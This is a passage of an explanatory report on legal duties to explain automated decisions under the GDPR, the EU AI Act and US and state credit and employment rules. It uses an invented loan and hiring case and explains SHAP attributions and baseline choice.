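Part of the fine therefore concerned information that Uber owed all drivers in advance, not its answer to a driver who asked why it had blocked him. The fine should not count as one for failing to explain individual decisions. The full decision could still influence how lawyers read Article 15(1)(h), because Article 13 uses the same phrase about the logic involved. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson strongly disagreed with the decision and said that the company's policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

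### "The role of the AI system"

Article 86 of the AI Act divides the explanation differently. In the consolidated text published by the European Commission, the deployer must explain both the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". These are largely the same when software refuses an application by itself, but they differ when a person makes the final decision.

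Suppose the applicant in the loan case wants a mortgage, so the consumer credit directive does not apply. A loan officer sees her score of 14 next to a letter from her employer announcing a pay rise, and turns her down. To explain the system's role, the bank has to tell her that the system produced a score and when the officer saw it. She also needs to know whether the bank's rules allowed the officer to approve an application that scored below 20. If they did not, the officer's involvement was a formality, and the applicant's GDPR right may apply after all.

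The Uber deactivation case shows what can count as evidence of human involvement in a decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and the court saw no sign that Uber had contacted them or heard their side. The court found human intervention sufficiently plausible for a fourth driver, who had been interviewed in person before the deactivation. A rejected job candidate who is told only that "a member of our team reviewed your application" receives no comparable evidence.

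### "The main elements of the decision"

The main elements are the reasons for the decision, whether or not they came from the AI system. The loan officer may have overlooked the low score because of the expected pay rise and refused the mortgage because the house seemed overpriced. Even an accurate analysis of the scoring model could then give the applicant the wrong reason. Conversely, a recruiter may reject a candidate for lacking a driving licence, but have looked for such gaps only in applications that the system had ranked low. A letter that mentions only the licence would omit how the AI system contributed.

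It is less clear how far the deployer has to explain the AI system's output. The sensible view is that the more the human decision-maker relied on the output, the more the deployer has to tell the affected person about what produced it. Recital 171 of the Act supports this view, because the explanation it describes should give people a basis for exercising their rights. An applicant who learns only that her credit score was low has nothing specific to dispute. A bank could argue that it need not explain how the score came about, since Article 86 refers to the main elements of the decision and not of the output, and "your credit score was too low" is one of those elements. This reading fits the words but would make the right almost worthless whenever an officer followed the score.

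One word in Recital 171 also favours deployers. The recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output of a high-risk system, whereas Article 86 requires only a decision "on the basis of" that output. An employer may well argue that it owes no explanation if the AI ranking was a minor consideration. The candidate has the better argument on the text, because a recital cannot override an article.

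### An advocate's reading of Article 86

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), an association of national consumer groups, takes a broad view of these duties in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). BEUC campaigned for Article 86, and its paper proposes how EU guidelines should interpret the right, so it is not a neutral account of settled law.

BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should guide the interpretation of Article 86. Both concern a right to an explanation, and both use the word "meaningful". The Court also determined what the GDPR right covers by considering what people need the information for, and BEUC applies the same method to the AI Act. In its view, the deployer should disclose the purpose of the system, the types of personal data and the specific data it used, any other inputs, and how it used them to reach the outcome.

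Most of this follows fairly easily from the text. A deployer can hardly describe a system's role without mentioning its purpose, and the specific data will often be among the main elements. But the analogy is weak in one respect, because the Court relied on the GDPR's right to contest a decision, and Article 86 gives no such right against the deployer.

BEUC relies instead on Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. It concludes that an explanation must help a consumer recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, biased data or poor validation. It even argues that deployers must disclose violations that matter for this purpose. This goes well beyond "the main elements of the decision taken" in Article 86. A bank that bought its scoring system may not know whether the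 provider validated it properly, and Article 86 does not require the bank to report its own breaches to the people it turned down.

The argument is stronger for rights outside the AI Act. BEUC gives the example of someone who suspects age or gender discrimination and needs enough information to rely on equality law. Recital 171 refers to people's rights without limiting them to those in the Act, so a court could well accept that an explanation should reveal whether a person's age affected the result.

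BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse an explanation. Both ideas would fix gaps, but guidelines cannot add duties that the article does not contain.

### A checklist for the content

The checklist marks each item as stated in law, held by a court or only argued for. The GDPR rows assume that the bank's software refused a consumer loan by itself, while the Article 86 rows assume that a loan officer refused a mortgage after seeing the score. In the example, the bank learned of the missed payment from a credit agency.

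| Item | Status | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of an automated decision | Stated in law (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | Software refused the application and no person took part |
| The significance and expected consequences | Stated in law (Article 15(1)(h)) | The bank refuses any application with a score below 20 |
| The person's data and, if they came from elsewhere, their source | Stated in law (Article 15(1)) | Income of 32,000 euros, savings of 3,000 euros, one missed payment reported by a credit agency, two years in the job |
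| Which of those data the decision used | Held by a court (Court of Justice) | All four |
| The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | Held by a court (Court of Justice) | The bank adds points for income, savings and years in the job and deducts points for missed payments; she scored 14 |
| The reason for any difference between the result shown to the person and the one actually used | Held by a court (Court of Justice) | Needed only if the bank had shown her a different score |
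| How much each item counted, and in which direction | Held by a court (Bayreuth and, according to PPC Land, Wiesbaden), but not by the Court of Justice | Income added 16 points, savings 6 and the job 2; the missed payment took away 10 |
| How far different data would have changed the result | Held by a court (Court of Justice) to be one possible form of explanation, not a duty | Without the missed payment she would have scored 24 and received the loan |
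| The formula and the exact intervals | Argued for (the Vienna court's expert); a complex formula is not enough on its own | Score = 0.5 × income + 2 × savings − 10 × missed payments + years in current job; no intervals |
| Other scores from the same rule, for comparison | Argued for (the Vienna court's expert) | Scores from the six months before and after hers |
| The role of the AI system | Stated in law (AI Act, Article 86) | The officer saw the score of 14 before deciding and was free to depart from it |
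| The main elements of the decision | Stated in law (Article 86) | The officer accepted the score because of the pay rise but considered the house overpriced |
| The quality of human oversight, data and validation | Argued for (BEUC) | Whether anyone had tested the scoring rule, and how the bank supervises its officers |

The bank could explain the automated refusal in a short reply that covers the items with legal or judicial support. It would tell the applicant that its software alone had refused the loan because she scored 14 and needed 20. It would say that her income had added 16 points, her savings 6 and her time in the job 2, while a missed payment reported by the agency had taken away 10. If the bank also followed the Court's suggestion, it would add that she would have scored 24 without that entry. If she had never missed a payment, she would then know which entry to dispute, where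 it came from, and that correcting it should get her the loan.

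## Finding out how the decision was made

The bank in the invented loan case can write its short reply because it holds every fact the reply contains. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that in real cases the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence, because several companies each hold part of it. Someone has to collect that evidence before anyone can draft an explanation.

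### Who holds which facts

Suppose the bank buys its scoring system from a software company and its payment histories from a credit agency. The agency knows who reported the missed payment and when. The software company knows how it built the decision function, how well the function performed in tests and what each update changed. The bank has the application, the score, the cut-off of 20 and any rules it applies afterwards. If a loan officer makes the final decision, only the officer knows the reasons unless the bank records them.

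*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides AI-assisted screening of job candidates into five stages. A parser first extracts facts such as qualifications from the CV and the job description. The system then turns both into vectors (long lists of numbers) and scores the candidate by how similar the vectors are. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The system then ranks the candidates to produce a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the decision.

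A mistake at an early stage can be invisible later. If the parser misses a certificate because the CV has an unusual layout, the recruiter may see only a low score. Some systems compare weighted keywords, so an employer can look up which words matched. Most newer ones use vectors, and the employer cannot read any reasons from these because their individual numbers have no plain meaning. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at an Italian bank, add that a provider may build its system on another company's general-purpose model and never receive the technical information it needs. The employer and the candidate then lack that information too.

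### What the provider must hand over

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online edition of the amended text, lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also cover the system's technical ability to "provide information that is relevant to explain its output" (point 13(3)(b)(iv)) and include information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately (point 13(3)(b)(vii)).

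Both points apply only "where applicable". A software company whose system produces only a score could argue that it has no explanation function to describe, and point (iv) does not clearly require it to build one. The bank could reply that Article 13(1) requires the system to be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. But Article 13(1) ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to explain decisions is in a different chapter, in Article 86. A provider might therefore comply with Article 13 and still leave the bank unable to explain a refusal.

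Instructions for use also describe the system in general, so the bank cannot learn from them why one applicant scored 14. To find out, it needs the system to produce the relevant information with each score, or the provider to supply it on request. Article 13 guarantees neither, so a careful bank would require one or the other in the purchase contract. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, which describe how to interpret an explanation, could also help providers meet their transparency duties.

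### What the logs contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. Article 12(3) prescribes specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. An employer's system for ranking applicants can therefore comply without recording which recruiter looked at the ranking.

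*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added logging to its AI product in about 32 hours of work. The developers could then trace the model's inputs and outputs, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual who checked the output. Recording individuals would have required changing how users log in and could have raised privacy problems.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, checks whether logs contain the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output and the operator's identity, and whether they link to the version of the system. For hiring and credit, Article 12 doesn't spell out all of these items, but an explanation is hard to write without them. Jankov and Piernot report that companies often log what goes into and out of an AI service but omit the model version, the thresholds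 and any later processing. If the supplier has since updated the model, the company may be unable to establish which version produced the result.

Deployers also do not have to keep logs indefinitely. Under Article 26(6), they must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law requires. If a candidate asks for an explanation after eight months, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log. If the log was only on the provider's servers, the employer may never have had to keep it.

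Logging and oversight are separate duties, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, and both are among those postponed to December 2027. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty but still be useless to someone trying to oversee the system. Such a log can also be useless to someone trying to explain a decision, who needs to know how the entries relate to the result.

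### What people must learn beforehand

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give some information before anyone asks for an explanation. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are subject to the system. Job applicants depend on this second duty because they do not yet work for the employer.

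Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires organisations to tell people only that they are subject to the use of a high-risk AI system. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR go further for solely automated decisions, requiring controllers to provide meaningful information about the logic involved even if nobody asks for it. To meet this duty properly, a bank has to find out how its system works before it refuses the first applicant.

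### A recruiter who sees a ranking

Suppose 200 people apply for a job that involves visiting customers. An AI system gives one candidate 58 points out of 100, mainly because she has only two years' experience. The employer invites everyone with 70 points or more to an interview, and a recruiter reads the remaining applications. The candidate would rank 41st by score, but the employer's software lists internal applicants first, which moves her down to 47th. The recruiter sees her score and rank, opens her CV and rejects her because it does not mention a driving licence.

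To explain this decision later, the employer needs at least the following record:

| Item | Who usually holds it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, as the system read them, and their sources | The deployer and any data supplier | Her CV, from which the parser extracted two years' experience |
| Model version and settings | The provider | The version in use on the day of the ranking |
| Score | The deployer, or the provider if it runs the system | 58 out of 100 |
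| Threshold | The deployer | 70 for an automatic interview |
| Later rules | The deployer | Internal applicants come first, which moved her from 41st to 47th |
| The reviewer's action | The deployer, if it records individual users | The recruiter saw the score and rank, read the CV and rejected her, although free to invite her |
| The reviewer's reasons | Only the reviewer, unless written down | No driving licence on the CV |

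An analysis of the score would point to her short experience, which is not why the recruiter rejected her. She might spend two years gaining more experience and then be rejected again because of the licence. If she has a licence and simply left it off her CV, one email could have cleared up the problem.

Mentioning only the licence would also mislead her, because with 70 points she would have gone straight to an interview. The employer therefore has to tell her that, because of her score, a recruiter who knew that score decided on her application, and that the recruiter turned her down because her CV mentioned no licence. Under Article 86, the first fact describes the role of the AI system and the second is a main element of the decision.

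The recruiter's reason is the easiest information to lose. A recruiter who rejects 150 people cannot be expected to remember each of them months later, so the recruiter has to write down each reason on the day of the decision. Even then, the reason may be a rationalisation if the low score led the recruiter to look for a fault. The employer could test this by checking whether recruiters accepted the same fault in candidates with higher scores, but only if it kept records of those candidates too.

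*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss this human part of a decision. It proposes recording when people checked the system, when authority passed between system and person, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its hiring example is invented, so it does not show whether busy recruiters would keep such records accurately.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, some companies think an organisational chart is enough to prove this. A chart doesn't show whether the recruiter was free to disagree with the ranking or ever did. Better evidence includes records of who the reviewer was, what power they had to decide and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

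### When the evidence never arrives

If the provider will not say which model version produced a score, the employer must still give the candidate an explanation. Article 86 contains no exception for deployers whose suppliers withhold information. The employer can report what it knows, such as the score and the recruiter's reasons, but it should not invent an account of the model. If the score largely determined the result, this may not be enough for a meaningful explanation.

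The affected person faces a similar problem, because she may have to prove that a score led to a refusal when only the lender knows how it used the score. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a recent case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A man had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from a single bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA did not explain the difference.

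According to Pfitzer, the court accepted that a refusal soon after the lender receives a score can be enough evidence that the score mattered. This helps people who cannot see how the lender decided. The court also required comprehensible explanations, but the details remain unsettled. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court set aside the earlier rulings and that a court in Dresden must hear four cases again.

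### Trade secrets and other people's data

Sometimes an organisation has the facts but claims that they are a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria did in CK's case. The Court of Justice accepted in paragraphs 67 to 76 of its judgment that access must respect the rights of others, including trade secrets and third parties' personal data, but it did not accept that these interests justify withholding everything.

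A controller that believes some of the information is protected must submit it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot fix the result of the weighing in advance.

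The judgment leaves unclear whether the controller must submit the information as soon as it withholds something or only after the person complains. It also leaves open whether the authority should use the information to test the explanation. The Vienna court had suggested that a judge could do this by comparing CK's score with other people's scores, without showing her their data. The Court of Justice mentioned submission only as a way to decide how much she may see, but a judge who has the real calculation would almost certainly notice that the agency had described a different one.

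All of this concerns the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act has no comparable procedure, although a court could well apply the same approach.

### Copying and gaming

A company may fear that explanations will let competitors copy its model. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can meet this test, and the invented loan shows how a competitor could copy one. The bank's letter tells the applicant how many points each of her entries added or took away, so anyone with that one letter can work out the entire formula by dividing the points by the amounts she entered.

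The risk is much smaller for a model with hundreds of features that affect one another, because one applicant's result reveals little about anyone else's. The Court of Justice also cited guidelines under which controllers need not disclose the full algorithm. And a formula is of limited use to a competitor who lacks the data to put into it.

SCHUFA's decision to publish the points in its new score suggests that a credit agency can publish this information and stay in business. This is only a partial answer, though, because journalists found further SCHUFA models alongside the public one, including a separate score for mortgages, according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). SCHUFA has denied being less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

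The other fear is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. If the loan applicant learns that savings of 6,000 euros would have been enough, she could borrow 3,000 euros from her brother for a week and reapply. Her score would reach 20, but she would be no more likely to repay.

The strength of this argument depends on the feature. A clean payment history is harder to fake, and if the applicant really saves the money, the bank has no reason to object. The bank can also ask for several months of account statements. Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection, where a person who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it and continue the fraud. For credit scores, the Court of Justice suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is the information a bank worried about gaming would want to withhold.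 To withhold it, the bank would have to persuade an authority or court that a trade secret or another protected right is at stake.

The procedure works less well when the secret belongs to a supplier, because a bank cannot submit a formula it has never seen. Data protection authorities can demand information from controllers and from processors, the companies that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. A supplier that runs the scoring system for the bank is usually a processor. A supplier that sold the bank a finished model and does not handle the applicants' data may be neither, in which case the authority cannot use this power to get the formula from it.

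## Explaining a decision by listing reasons

A lender that has all the facts about a refusal still has to decide which to put in the letter. American lenders have had to do this since the 1970s, because US credit law entitles refused applicants to a short list of the main reasons. Lenders now often use software that picks these reasons by calculating how much each feature lowered the applicant's score. The reasons it picks depend heavily on whom it compares the applicant with.

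### The US reasons notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it gave applicants a right to the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell a consumer about a refusal. The lender must either include its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. This duty applies whether software, a loan officer or both made the decision, so she doesn't have to prove that a computer was involved.

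Regulation B requires a lender's notice to be specific and to state the principal reasons for the decision. The lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. In the invented loan case, "you scored 14 and needed 20" would therefore not count as a reason.

Regulation B does not require a specific number of reasons, but its official commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the use of credit reports, a lender that relied on a credit agency's score must list up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must add recent credit enquiries as a fifth if they were also a key factor.

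According to the commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. This is clearer than Article 86 of the AI Act, which leaves deployers to work out how the system's role relates to the human's reasons. But the commentary asks for very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time.

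Regulation B also comes with a sample form, a checklist of about two dozen reasons such as "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "limited credit experience". A lender that uses the form properly has met its duty to give reasons. Under the instructions, ticking the closest box is not enough if the real reason is missing from the list. The form has a line for other reasons.

### The consumer bureau's withdrawn circulars

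The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau said that lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender has to be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

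In the second circular, CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist when its reasons did not accurately or specifically describe the real ones. If a lender marked someone down because of their profession, for example, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" might not be enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

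CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew together. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary to reduce compliance burdens. A withdrawal this broad is weak evidence that the bureau thought either circular misread the law.

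The Act and Regulation B still require specific, principal reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models. The warning about ticking the closest box also still applies, because it comes from the instructions to the form. The amendments to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not reasons notices. Lenders have mainly lost the bureau's examples of what counts as specific, and applicants have lost a clear sign that the bureau would act against a lender that could not explain its own model.

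### Colorado and California from January 2027

Federal law gives rejected job applicants much less. An employer that relied on a background report must give the applicant a copy and a chance to dispute it, but does not have to give reasons for the rejection. Some states are beginning to require reasons.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making in employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer whose system materially influenced an unfavourable decision to describe the decision and the system's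 role in plain language within 30 days. The affected person can then ask how to correct her data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

The notice section of the law does not mention reasons, but instructs the attorney general to write rules on what the notice must contain. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires deployers to state the principal reasons "with specificity". As in Regulation B, a reference to internal standards is insufficient. The draft goes further in several ways:

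- If a score was a principal reason, the deployer must disclose it and the data behind it. A landlord might have to say that a tenant received a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage, based on her rental history and credit score.
- If the deployer inferred something about the person, such as her socioeconomic status, it must identify the inference and the data it came from.
- If a single fact triggered an automatic refusal, the deployer must name it.
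- A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons breaks the law.

The last rule would restore in Colorado what the bureau's 2022 circular had said for the whole country, and would apply it to more than credit. Colorado also gives deployers more help than the EU's AI Act does. The system's developer must supply the information reasonably necessary for the notice, subject to trade secrets. Both the developer and the deployer must keep records for at least three years, whereas the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

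The draft's examples of specific reasons are less demanding, and one is simply "health condition information". In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill objects that an applicant cannot investigate a reason like "employment information". If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record and question how the employer counted. The criticism is sound, and the employer would need to add only a few words to address it.

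The department replaced the August text with an interim draft on 6 October. The draft presumes that an output about a person influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to this presumption on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing that a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the review was independent, and a rejected applicant has no means of collecting such evidence.

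Crenshaw also opposes a duty to disclose a person's final score on request, because competitors might use scores to reconstruct the model. That risk is much smaller than with a letter that lists the points for each feature.

Lenders in Colorado can usually send one letter instead of two, because the federal notice of reasons is enough if it also contains what state law requires. The new state law will therefore matter most to people refused jobs or homes.

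California's new rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but to fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that decide without human involvement, and only businesses above certain size or data thresholds. A reviewer counts as human involvement if they understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the power to change the decision. People can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. This is closer to the GDPR's right of access than to a reasons notice, because the business only has to answer people who ask and does not have to identify the principal reasons. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal rules.

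A 2026 Connecticut bill is closer to the federal model. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), the bill requires employers to disclose the principal reasons for an unfavourable automated decision and how much the system's output contributed to the decision.

### How software measures each feature's part

To list the principal reasons, a lender can rank the features by feature attribution. The contributions, written φ (phi), add up to the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline score:

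f(x) = baseline score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

The calculation is easy for the loan rule. The bank subtracts the baseline value from the applicant's value and multiplies the result by the feature's weight. If the average applicant earns 42,000 euros and this applicant earns 32,000, her income contributes 0.5 × (32 − 42) = −5 points.

Many models do not give each feature a fixed weight, because the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the bank took off another 6 points from anyone who had both a missed payment and less than three years in their job. It is not obvious which of the two features should carry the 6 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. Applied to a model, the method starts with the baseline values and swaps in the applicant's own values one at a time.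 It records how far the score moves when feature j goes in, repeats this for every possible order of the features, and takes the average. In symbols:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the baseline group. The second bracket is the change in the average score from adding j to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

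If the baseline person has no missed payment and a long-held job, the score loses the extra 6 points only when the second of the two features is added. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each receives −3. This split is fair, but it could mislead the applicant into thinking that staying longer in her job would win back only 3 of those points, when it would win back all 6.

With four features there are 16 sets to consider, but with 100 features there are more than 10³⁰. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) in 2017 to make the idea practical. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution using a sample of the sets, and a later version calculates the contributions efficiently for models made of decision trees, such as random forests.

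Software commonly fills in the features outside S in one of two ways. The first draws their values from the baseline group regardless of the applicant's other values. This can create impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's scores for them may be meaningless. The second draws only on people who resemble the applicant in the features already swapped in. This avoids impossible people, but it can assign a contribution to a feature the model never uses. For example, the loan rule ignores age, yet age could receive a negative contribution because younger people tend to have spent less time in their jobs. A US lender could not list age as a reason on that basis, because Regulation B's commentary limits the reasons to factors the system scored.

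Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, used earlier research to rate ten explanation methods from 1 to 5. SHAP received 5 both for including only features that influenced the output and for including all of them, provided that the software computes its values exactly. ChatGPT made the first estimates, and the researchers changed all of them. The ratings are therefore judgements, and they are meaningful only for comparing the ten methods. The researchers also warn that SHAP is sensitive to the choice of baseline group.

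### Compared with whom?

The loan case shows how much the baseline matters. The bank's rule, the applicant's data and her score of 14 are the same in every row of the table. The figures in brackets are income and savings in thousands of euros, missed payments and years in the job.

| Compared with | Baseline score | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Years in job | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
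| Zero for every feature | 0 | +16 | +6 | −10 | +2 | Missed payment |
| Average applicant (42, 5, 0.4, 5) | 32 | −5 | −4 | −6 | −3 | Missed payment |
| Average approved applicant (48, 9, 0.1, 6) | 47 | −8 | −12 | −9 | −4 | Savings |
| Average applicant just above the cut-off (34, 3, 0.5, 3) | 21 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −1 | Missed payment |

When she is compared with the average applicant, the missed payment is the main reason for her low score. When she is compared with the average approved applicant, the main reason is her savings, because approved applicants have much larger savings than applicants in general. Her savings do not matter when she is compared with people who only just got a loan, because those people have no more savings than she has. The short reply in the EU checklist, in which her income "added 16 points", made her modest income look like an advantage because it used zero as the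 baseline.

All four rows are perfectly faithful to the loan rule, so the choice between them depends on what the applicant wants to know. A comparison with all applicants shows what is unusual about her, and a comparison with everyone who was approved shows how she differs from a typical borrower. But many borrowers pass the cut-off easily, and she did not need 9,000 euros in savings to get the loan. If she wants to know why the bank turned her down, the comparison with people just above the cut-off is the most useful, although that group may be small and its averages may change from month to month.

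The commentary on Regulation B addressed this problem long before SHAP. It describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can find the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. In the loan case, comparing the applicant with either average puts the missed payment first, so the bank would struggle to defend a baseline that puts savings first.

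The choice of baseline matters less if the bank lists all four features, since it then changes only their order. If the bank gives only two reasons, the applicant learns about her missed payment and income under one baseline, and about her savings and missed payment under another. A bank with hundreds of features has to leave most of them out, so it could pick a baseline that keeps an awkward reason off the list. It should fix the baseline before it sees any individual case and tell the applicant which baseline it uses.

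### From numbers to sentences

The bank still has to turn the contributions into a letter, and each step can change what the applicant learns.

The bank first has to combine features that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose its model used three features for savings instead of one: the current balance, the lowest balance in the past six months and the number of days overdrawn. They contribute −5, −4.5 and −2.5 relative to the average approved applicant. If the bank ranks every feature separately, the top four are the missed payment (−9), income (−8), the current balance (−5) and the lowest balance (−4.5). The letter would then give almost the same reason twice and leave out her short time in the job (−4). If the bank adds the three savings features together, savings rank first with −12 and her short time in the job is back in the top four.

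Adding the contributions of the features in a group is simple, but when features interact, the total may differ from the contribution calculated for the group as a single feature. The groups should also make sense to the applicant. Grouping features by statistical correlation is a poor way to achieve this, because income may correlate with postcode, and putting both under "financial circumstances" could hide the fact that her address counted against her.

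The bank then removes the features that raised her score and shortens the list. Four reasons is a reasonable maximum, but a lender should not add weak ones just to reach it. If the bank compares her with people just above the cut-off, her missed payment accounts for 5 of the 7 points separating her from them, while her income and time in the job account for 1 each. The missed payment is enough of a reason here, and listing the other two would make them look more important than they were.

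Finally, the bank has to name each reason, but the sample form accurately describes only two of the model's four features. "Length of employment" covers the years in her job, and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" covers the missed payment. The closest box for her income is "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but that would be inaccurate because the bank's rule doesn't use the amount she wants to borrow. The form has no box for low savings. The bank would have to write its own wording for income and savings, even though its model is very simple.

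Better wording would also tell her what to check. For example, the bank could write: "We refused your application mainly because a credit agency reported one missed payment. Most applicants who narrowly qualify for a loan have no more savings than you." The second sentence goes beyond what US law requires, but it could stop her from spending a year saving because she believed low savings had caused the refusal. The bank would have to check that that sentence is true of most such applicants, since an average alone cannot show this.

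### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers argue that lenders should avoid this problem by using models that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

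The argument is strongest against explanations that replace a complex model with a simpler copy. It applies less directly to SHAP, which does not try to predict the model's output for other people. An exact SHAP value can correctly answer a narrow question, but an applicant will probably take it as an answer to a broader one, such as what would happen if her income rose. Günther and colleagues cite a 2025 mathematical result that feature attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. SHAP can also be unstable or open to manipulation. Post-hoc attributions are therefore most reliable for models that are already fairly simple, which supports Rudin's conclusion.

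Rudin also rejected the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one example, three short rules based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin reasoned that when many different models fit the same data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

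Evidence from the kind of data that lenders use mostly supports this, with some qualifications. Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015 and found that random forests predicted default better than logistic regression, the industry's traditional readable method. But logistic regression is no longer the best readable option. Generalised additive models keep the structure of the loan rule and replace each fixed weight with a curve:

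f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

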